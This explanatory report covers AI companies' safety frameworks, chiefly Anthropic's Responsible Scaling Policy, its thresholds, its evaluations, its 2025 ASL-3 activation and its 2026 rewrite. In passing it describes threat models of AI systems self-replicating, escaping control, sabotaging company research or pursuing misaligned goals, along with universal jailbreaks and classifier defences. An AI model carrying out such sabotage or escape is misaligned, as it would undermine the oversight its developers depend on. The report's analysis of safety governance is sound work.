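# Corporate safety levels for AI models and the feasibility of industry-wide standards

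## What a safety level is and why developers adopted them

A safety level is a tier in an AI company's scheme for sorting its models by how dangerous they could be. The company promises to take stronger precautions at higher tiers. These schemes cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They address a few severe harms, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or escape their developers' control.

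Anthropic published the first such scheme in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have one in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The documents have various names (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but this report calls them all "safety frameworks". Each company wrote its own levels and chose its own tests. Legislators, researchers and the companies themselves have since considered whether the whole industry could use one set of levels, with somebody outside the companies checking.

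### From a feared harm to a delayed release

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by one of the people who helped develop the idea, follows a single harm from start to finish. Most company frameworks use much the same sequence.

The developer begins with a concrete story of harm. In the primer's example, someone without expertise makes and releases a chemical or biological weapon with an AI model in place of an expert adviser. The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The primer sets this threshold at the ability to coach such a person to a substantial chance of success. Its notes roughly define the person as someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a substantial chance as better than one in ten.

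The developer then tests the model and compares the result with the threshold. Since no test reproduces the real task, a careful developer leaves a safety buffer by acting when the results come near the threshold, before there is proof that the model has crossed it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies differ in the buffers they leave and in how often they test.

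A model at or near the threshold needs safeguards to lower the risk it poses. To limit misuse, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors what people ask, and has testers try to break through these defences. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft, because anyone who has them can undo the refusal training. Open-weight models are hard to safeguard for the same reason, since anyone can download their weights.

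If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release, and in the strict version it also stops developing the model or even storing it. The whole promise, "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place before going on", is called an if-then commitment. The commitment to halt gives the other steps their force, but METR found conditions for halting a release in only nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in only eight.

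Before that, someone must judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum is the large developers' industry association, and its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) treats this judgment as a second threshold that applies after the first. The tests are loosely worded. OpenAI's is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon's is whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, so the company that wants to release the model decides what counts as sufficient.

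### What the tests can rule out

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations for weapons aim to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available to them. In the ideal experiment described by the Carnegie Endowment, researchers would recruit capable people with no relevant expertise and give all of them basic equipment, textbooks and a search engine. They would also give half of them the model, tell everyone to make the weapon, and count the successes in each group.

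Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks using a harmless organism that is similarly difficult to work with. They can also have a human expert play a future model over chat, which reveals where novices get stuck. The cheapest substitute, and the usual one in 2024, was a set of biology and chemistry questions.

Because question sets are easier than the real task, a model that does badly on them probably cannot coach a weapon-maker, but one that does well may or may not be able to. This became a practical problem as models improved. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could no longer rule out help with biological weapons, although nobody had shown that the models could provide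 it.

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a plainly worded question may succeed with better instructions, further training or extra tools. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look safer, and a company in a hurry has little incentive to test more thoroughly. Only seven of METR's twelve frameworks include a commitment to full elicitation, the lowest count for any element on its list. Scores can also be too high if the test questions were in the model's training data, because the model can then answer from memory.

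Uplift must also be measured against a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in 2023, from a marginal one, which moves as rival products improve. Under a marginal baseline, danger can build up even if every company stays within its limit, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep". In a hypothetical case, if companies accept any model that adds no more than two percentage points to a novice's chance of success over what is already on the market, five successive releases could raise that chance by ten points. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a company that keeps to one may lose ground to rivals with weaker safeguards.

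### Four places to draw the line

Thresholds can measure capability, among other things. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives an example of a capability threshold: a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

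An outcome threshold is based on a disaster and the scenarios that lead to it. Meta places a model at its critical level if the model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios, so a model that is excellent at biology does not reach that level if attackers could carry out the scenario without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Meta's reasoning that a capability alone is not enough to judge whether a model will enable harm.

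A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

The easier a quantity is to measure, the less directly it relates to harm. A developer knows its training compute early and fairly exactly, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and a very large model may be harmless. Risk is the main concern, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to work out a rate. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for safeguards,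 and risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds.

That seems right to me as a description of the best available practice—

though Koessler and colleagues also point out a weakness in capability thresholds: companies have tended to set them by whether a harm is possible, with little weight on how likely it is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds a different complaint, that thresholds of this kind settle what a developer must do as capability rises and leave nearly open who may then obtain the capability.

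### Biosafety and the 2023 proposal

The idea of numbered levels comes from microbiology. American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. The lowest is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and the highest, which requires sealed suits or cabinets, is for agents such as the Ebola virus. Anthropic described its AI Safety Levels as "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels, in a passage that the Carnegie Endowment quotes.

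AI safety levels only loosely resemble the biosafety levels used in laboratories. A microbiologist usually knows which organism they will handle before choosing a containment level, but a developer has to find out what a model can do after building it, and its capabilities may change when someone gives it a new tool. Public health agencies also write the biosafety levels for everyone, whereas an AI company writes its own.

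The link between test results and a pause came from METR, which in September 2023 still went by the name ARC Evals. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. METR wanted every policy to cover five things:

- limits, the observations that would make further scaling unsafe
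- protections, the measures that the developer needs in order to contain the risk
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warning signs
- response, including readiness to pause if protections lag behind
- accountability, so that outsiders can verify that the developer keeps its word

METR mainly argued that people who disagree about AI could agree on such a policy. Someone who expects catastrophe soon would expect the tests to force a halt, while someone who thinks the worry is premature would expect them to force no changes. With a policy, a company would also know which protections to work on first. Anthropic has said that its security and other safety teams had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its third level. And companies would gain practice with tests and safeguards that regulators could later draw on.

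These arguments come largely from the people who devised the scheme, which is a reason to discount them a little. But those people also acknowledged its limits. METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and in October 2023, in response to readers' concerns, it revised the text to clarify that it did not intend such policies to replace regulation. It also warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch real dangers without constant false alarms.

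Many of the companies that adopted frameworks later probably did so because of a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and most of the twelve frameworks on METR's list came after that.

### Five kinds of rule

People use the term "AI safety standards" for at least five arrangements, which differ in who can act on a breach.

| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
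|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The company | Its own staff and board, with outsiders reading what it publishes | Criticism, unless a law gives the framework force |
| Joint pledge | Several companies, often with a government as host | Usually nobody with power to inspect | Bad publicity |
| Technical standard | A committee of specialists | Nobody, until a customer, certifier or regulator adopts it | Nothing by itself |
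| Outside certification | The certifier, or the standards body whose text it applies | The certifier, by test or audit | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| Law | A legislature, often with detail from a regulator | A regulator, prosecutor or court | Fines, orders or other legal penalties |

China has examples of two of these. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a December 2024 pledge in which seventeen Chinese companies promised to assess models for safety before making them public. It also describes GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended technical standard that covers 31 categories of risk, mostly related to content, discrimination and consumer rights. Certification, familiar from the safety marks on electrical appliances, requires a supply of qualified auditors for frontier models. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment still described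 an ecosystem of such auditors as something that might emerge.

The forms also combine. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so the company writes the rules and the state can act if it breaks them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a company may use it to demonstrate compliance with binding duties under the AI Act.

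The Carnegie primer outlined a sequence in which companies would experiment, then formal standards and audits would develop, and regulation would come once the practices had matured. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 a year after the primer appeared, well before any common standard for catastrophic risks existed. The state could regulate without one because the law lets companies choose their own thresholds.

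### Why two cautious companies may both release

In 2023, METR recognized that its proposal could fail if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones continued as fast as they could. This problem can arise even without an incautious developer, as an example with two companies and illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose developers A and B have each built a model that crosses a threshold, and neither has its safeguards ready. Each can delay or release now. The market is worth 12. If they release at the same time, each gets 6; otherwise the first gets 10 and the second gets 2. Every release without safeguards also costs each company 3 on average, because an accident would bring lawsuits, bans and public anger against both.

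| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A releases** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B delays, A gets 6 by delaying and 7 by releasing. If B releases, A gets −1 by delaying and 0 by releasing. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by releasing, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 0, even though both judge the danger correctly and would prefer the 6 they would each get if both delayed.

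A promise to delay doesn't change the payoffs in the table, but a rule backed by inspections does. If an inspector fines companies 4 points for releasing without safeguards and catches half of all breaches, the expected fine is 2. A company that releases while its rival delays now gets 5, less than the 6 it would get by delaying too. If both release, each gets −2, less than the −1 it would get by delaying alone. Each company therefore does better to delay, whatever the other does. If the inspector catches only one breach in five, the expected fine falls to 0.8, which is less than the one point a company gains by releasing, so both release again.

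Detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine, and an inspector cannot detect that a company has crossed a threshold if only the company knows how to measure it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of existing frameworks, which often rely on companies' internal tests. It proposes a common minimum standard and a shared way of measuring, while still allowing any company to set itself a stricter limit.

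The example depends on assumptions that a sceptic can dispute. If an unsafe release reduced the responsible company's payoff by 5 instead of 3, releasing alone would bring only 5, and each company would delay out of self-interest. That may be true of ordinary product failures, but it is less plausible for a catastrophe, where most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. Real developers also face the choice again with every new model, and fear of retaliation may restrain them if each can see what the other is doing. A third developer beyond the inspector's reach would create a different problem. Carnegie Endowment concedes that incomplete enforcement could put responsible companies at a disadvantage, and notes that most other ways of reducing AI risk have the same problem.

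Anthropic has called safety "a collective action problem", as Anterola and colleagues record, and by mid-2025 the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had provisions for rivals with weaker protections, which the Frontier Model Forum has compared. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a comparable model without comparable protection, Anthropic could reconsider its own in similar circumstances, and Google wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to staying more protective than the competitor. In the table, such a clause spares a cautious company the −1 for delaying alone, and if the company uses it to release without safeguards, both companies end at 0. METR had recommended such a clause in 2023, on the condition that a company invoking it tell its employees, its board and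 the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

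## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and their first use in 2025

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers can follow one if-then commitment from its first draft to the first model that triggered it. Version 1.0 took effect in September 2023, and versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 followed between October 2024 and May 2025. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

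### The levels as first written

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) addressed only catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. People with access to a model might misuse it, or the model's mere existence might be dangerous, because someone could steal it or it could escape while staff were using it. Anthropic promised to have "containment" measures, mostly security, in place against the second risk before it trained a dangerous model, and "deployment" measures against misuse before anyone used one, including its own employees.

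ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. ASL-2 was for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. For example, a model might give information about bioweapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought that other companies' best models probably belonged there too.

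A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or by showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test for these signs with tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a worm that spreads to almost undefended computers or adding a feature to a piece of web software. The model would get ten tries at each task and pass if it succeeded once, since a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved quickly. Passing half the tasks would meet the threshold.

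Anthropic also counted a model as ASL-3 if further training costing less than 1% of the original training would bring out the dangerous ability. That much training is usually enough to undo refusal training, so a model's level depended on its underlying capabilities, regardless of whether it refused harmful requests.

Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but guessed that it would cover models that had become the main source of danger in a field such as cyberattacks, that could keep themselves running in the real world indefinitely, or whose theft would greatly help a malicious AI programme. It called this guess speculative because nobody had yet built such systems, and it promised to write the ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

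### The buffer and the promise to pause

Anthropic committed to testing for the next level each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, and at least every three months to catch gains from new tools and fine-tuning. Effective compute combines the amount of computing that goes into a model with improvements in method, so doubling both the computing and the method's efficiency counts as a fourfold increase. The tests were meant to give warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

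The sixfold buffer and the fourfold testing interval work together to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose that a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests give a warning from 100 units. A model at 99 units passes, but the next test, at 396 units, gives a warning while the model is still about a third below the danger point. If Anthropic had tested only at every tenfold increase, the model could have reached 990 units before the next test. This arrangement assumes that testers can tell how far a model is from the threshold, and that assumption turned out to be its weak point.

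If the containment measures for the next level were ready when a warning came, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't, it would stop training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If the danger proved real, training would resume only after Anthropic had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place. If a model had already overshot, staff would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

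*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government, described this promise to pause as perhaps the most notable thing in the policy. In Version 1.0, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could envisage loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. Otherwise, a rival's recklessness would not justify loosening them. Anthropic measured risk against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom".

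### Thresholds and safeguards come apart

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used "ASL-3" for both a kind of model and a set of precautions. Version 2.0 (October 2024) kept the term only for the precautions. It listed capability thresholds separately, with the safeguards each one requires. These safeguards are divided into a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft.

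With this separation, a model that could automate AI research might need better security but no new filters against weapons questions. Under the old scheme, a model that reached the threshold in one field was treated as an ASL-3 model in every field.

Version 2.0 also reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than run a fixed set of tests and act if the model passed them. It had to identify the most likely routes to harm and test for the skills they require. It also had to try hard to draw those skills out of a version of the model without refusal training, and forecast how much more training might improve them. If it could not make the case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic foresaw that it might have to do this for long periods, with models that nobody could show to be either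 dangerous or safe.

The revision was looser in other respects. The maximum interval between full assessments went from three months to six, because Anthropic found that the shorter interval pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, arguing that the science could not support a precise figure. The ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggered ASL-3 and instead became a "checkpoint" that called for more tests. If a model lacked the required safeguards, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance before it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also added its clause about less careful rivals, and promised that if it ever lowered its safeguards for that reason, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

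It is hard to say whether version 2.0 was weaker overall. Its reversed burden of proof is stricter, and it decided the outcome in May 2025. But under version 1.0 an outsider could compare a test score with a published number, such as half of the autonomy tasks. Under version 2.0 the outsider has to judge whether Anthropic's argument is persuasive. An industry standard based on version 2.0 would have to get companies to exercise the same judgment, which is much harder than getting them to adopt the same number.

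### The thresholds of 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and split the threshold for automated AI research and development (AI R&D) into two.

| Threshold | Ability that reaches it | Safeguards it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | ASL-3 Deployment Standard and ASL-3 Security Standard |
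| CBRN-4 | Substantially improving the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme that has expert teams | ASL-4 standards expected, with their content left for a later update |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard, plus a written case that identifies the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them |
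| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, with a similar written case expected |

The numbers in the names can mislead, since AI R&D-4 calls for ASL-3 security.

An appendix defines the thresholds more exactly. For CBRN-3, Anthropic considers attackers who have funding and up to a year but start with no specialist knowledge. It compares what they could achieve using the full model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. Keeping this baseline fixed helps prevent risk creep. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme.

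Anthropic set the AI R&D-5 threshold at two years of progress in one year, based on the rate from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that the computing used for frontier models grew 4.2 times a year in that period, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training contributed a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give roughly 35 times a year. Two years of progress is therefore 35 squared, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true figure were 2, the unrounded threshold would fall from about 1,200 to about 550.

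Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks. It put them on a list of abilities to keep assessing, partly because defenders might use the same skills.

Version 2.1 also withdrew the promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Anthropic said that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so it would instead review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This reasonably describes how the policy had evolved, but the change also removed a deadline less than two months before it was due, when Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards.

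### Who enforces the policy

Most of the internal work falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who approves training and release decisions, checks major contracts and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), staff compile a Capability Report on what a model can do and, if it needs stronger protection, a Safeguards Report on whether that protection meets the standard. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether to go ahead. If they do, they must share the decision, the reports and any feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company acts on it. Anthropic consults the Trust, an outside body it set up, on changes to the policy, but only the board can approve them.

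Employees can report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a way to reach board members when the complaint is about the officer. The officer must tell the board promptly of any breach that poses a material risk, but can report minor ones in a quarterly summary. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

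To allow outside scrutiny, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports, notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, and commission an independent review about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its own procedures but do not judge whether its conclusions were right.

These checks go beyond a bare promise, but the same two people decide whether a model is safe enough and interpret the policy where its wording is ambiguous, and one of them is responsible for the company's revenue. The board and the Trust learn of a release beforehand, but the policy does not require their consent. It also gives nobody outside Anthropic the power to stop a release or impose a penalty. The payoffs in the two-company example therefore stay the same, apart from any damage a breach would do to Anthropic's reputation and its staff's trust.

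### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also reviewed its first year under version 1.0. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs changes to the policy, lists four places where it fell short of the letter of its rules:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
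- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic relied on rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls did more than minimal harm to safety. That is easy to accept for the late tests, which the company said had improved with the extra days. Weak elicitation is more serious, because a developer can't know how much it missed until it tries again with better methods. The missing buffer also matters, because without it the fourfold testing interval had no known margin, and a model could in principle have crossed a threshold between tests.

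Anthropic dealt with weak elicitation by tracking such gaps in future. It dealt with the other three problems mainly by changing the rules. It lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed tasks and the buffer. Some of those rules were probably bad, and a company should be able to fix bad rules, but a regulated company has to persuade someone else that the rule is at fault.

Anthropic deserves credit for its candour in the review, since an outsider would have struggled to discover any of the four breaches. But the review is limited as evidence, because the public knows only about the breaches that Anthropic found and chose to report.

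### Claude Opus 4 and the first activation

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It applied the ASL-3 standards to Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, according to the models' system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes alongside a model. No earlier Anthropic model had needed more than ASL-2.

Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that ASL-2 might still be enough and that the company was applying the stricter standard proactively. In its report on the activation, Anthropic explained that it had decided to do so before it knew whether its next model would need the stricter standard. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected them to need several rounds of improvement, which could begin only once they were in use.

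"Proactively" slightly understates how strict the policy is. Anthropic noted in its announcement that the higher standard applies both to a model that reaches a threshold and to one that the company has not shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, so its own rules required ASL-3. It did show that the model was sufficiently far below the next threshold, which ruled out a need for ASL-4.

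The doubt was about whether the model could help novices build bioweapons. Safety evaluators had found that it might, according to a TIME article summarised that day in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The policy sets no score at which such help becomes "significant". In a footnote to the CBRN-3 definition, Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, it keeps a confidential list of worrying abilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy is sensible because the list would be useful to an attacker, but it means the public cannot see exactly what Anthropic compares its test results with.

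Under the Deployment Standard, the main worry was the universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic set up classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to recognise dangerous content, to block weapons-related exchanges as they happen. More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards for signs of a jailbreak. Some users can have a version without the blocking, since people such as vaccine researchers may have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous material. The policy requires Anthropic to vet these users and replace the controls it lifts with others.

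Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic had limited the traffic leaving its systems as a security measure. Model weights fill very large files, so capping outbound data slows a theft, which makes it easier to notice. In its non-binding plans of October 2024, Anthropic had also listed requiring several people to approve access to the weights, allowing only authorised software to run on staff computers, and using fake weights as bait for intruders.

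This launch is the best evidence so far that a safety level can change what a company does. Anthropic built costly protections and applied them to its most capable model, although no law required them and it was not certain the model needed them. However, the launch did not test Anthropic's promise to pause, because the safeguards were ready by the release date.

### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 came into force eight days before the launch. Its only listed change was to a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 Security Standard must protect against.

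The standard covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and the less targeted kinds of state hacking. In version 2.0, the only employees Anthropic excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it promised to guard against most other insider risk. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can ask for temporary access. The standard still covers "basic" insider risk, from employees who have no such access and cannot ask for it.

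Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that requires the standard. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. The few employees able to steal the weights would therefore add little to the risk. At AI R&D-4, the feared harm is that an AI system sabotages the company's work from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

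The CBRN argument has a gap, because one employee could give everyone an unguarded model at once by posting the weights online, and Anthropic could not patch the copies as it can patch a jailbreak. If such a leak is unlikely enough to ignore, that must be because the employees who could do it are few and trustworthy, which is a weaker claim than that theft doesn't matter. If theft hardly mattered at CBRN-3, it would also be odd to require the Security Standard there.

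The change is more defensible than its timing suggests. People who work with the weights every day are the hardest group to defend against, and a standard that required stopping them might have been impossible for any AI company to meet. Anthropic also said that it would keep strengthening these protections as it prepared for higher levels. But it could have kept the standard and reported a shortfall, as it had done the previous October. Instead, it narrowed the standard just before it had to declare compliance, and described the revision as minor.

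As news of the activation came out, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made a broader charge of this kind, accusing the company of retreating from its promises just as they became binding. The withdrawn promise to define ASL-4 in advance fits that charge better than the footnote does. Version 1.0 had presented that promise as the safeguard that would keep the rules one step ahead of the models.

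Anthropic disclosed both changes, gave its reasons and had its board approve them, as the policy requires. The policy therefore allows the company to change a threshold when a model is close to reaching it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the limits of judgment

It was even harder to prove whether a model had crossed the AI research thresholds than the weapons thresholds. For weapons, testers can at least compare people who have a model with people who don't. To learn whether a model could replace a junior researcher, they have to decide what work a junior researcher does and how much of it the model could do unaided.

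Anthropic began preparing for that decision with Opus 4. In October 2025 it finished a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model pursues its own aims by, for example, tampering with the company's research. The policy did not yet require such a report, because Anthropic (2025) had judged that Opus 4 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. The company wrote one to practise the kind of argument a later model would need, and published it with reviews by an internal team and by METR. These reviews were closer to an outside check than anything the policy required at the time.

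When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first such model. Anthropic published the report on 10 February 2026 and said it had determined that the model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

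The admission is hard to reconcile with the rule Anthropic had applied to Opus 4 nine months earlier, when a failure to rule out CBRN-3 was enough to trigger ASL-3. Anthropic still claimed to have ruled out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6, though with less confidence than before. The practical difference may have been small, because AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals, and the sabotage report covered much of that case. But the next threshold, AI R&D-5, requires security that can withstand a hostile state, which no company can put in place in the weeks before a launch. If Anthropic's own staff, with full access to the model and its records, had to rely on subjective judgment at the lower threshold, an outside inspector would have had even less evidence to use.

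## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, two weeks after the company admitted that its judgment of Claude Opus 4.6 under the previous policy was partly subjective. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. It now promises less about its own conduct, commits to publishing more about its risks, and separately sets out what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

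### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

The new policy is built around four dangerous abilities. For each one, Anthropic lists the measures it expects to take regardless of what other companies do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
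|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significantly helping expert-backed teams to make new kinds of weapons, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument against well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about RAND's level SL4 |
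| Sabotage by an AI system that a company relies on heavily, for example by tampering with the training of its successor | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams, above all in AI | Ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development for other AI systems to analyse, and systematic checks on the models' goals | A strong argument that covers users backed by major states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

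Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights, and its SL5 level is meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

At CB-1, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. At CB-2, it thinks a model is dangerous enough to call for defences against well-resourced attackers, but it commits only to extending ASL-3-strength protections to more uses. In 2025, it had expected to need ASL-4 standards at the equivalent threshold.

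Under the recommendations, developers would make arguments, with few fixed tests or controls. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It concludes that third parties should decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Governments could do this through regulation, and until then auditors or standards bodies could do it by voluntary arrangement. Anthropic's proposal for an industry standard therefore depends on a competent outside judge, which did not exist in February 2026.

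Anthropic has dropped most of its AI Safety Levels system. In an appendix, it keeps the term for protections already in place, such as ASL-3. For future models, it has abandoned numbered levels with lists of required controls, an approach it found "overly rigid".

### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Two new documents now serve some of the levels' purposes. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend). Anthropic describes these goals as targets on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. The company will try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot reach them.

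One of Anthropic's February goals was to find jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting them. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated attacker, compared it with bounties held between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October. Another goal was only to launch "moonshot" security projects, which Anthropic reported doing in April. Anthropic decides how hard its goals are, but outsiders can see when it misses a deadline.

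Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, including any it uses for large-scale autonomous research. It must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify continuing. It must also report where its practice departed from the previous report.

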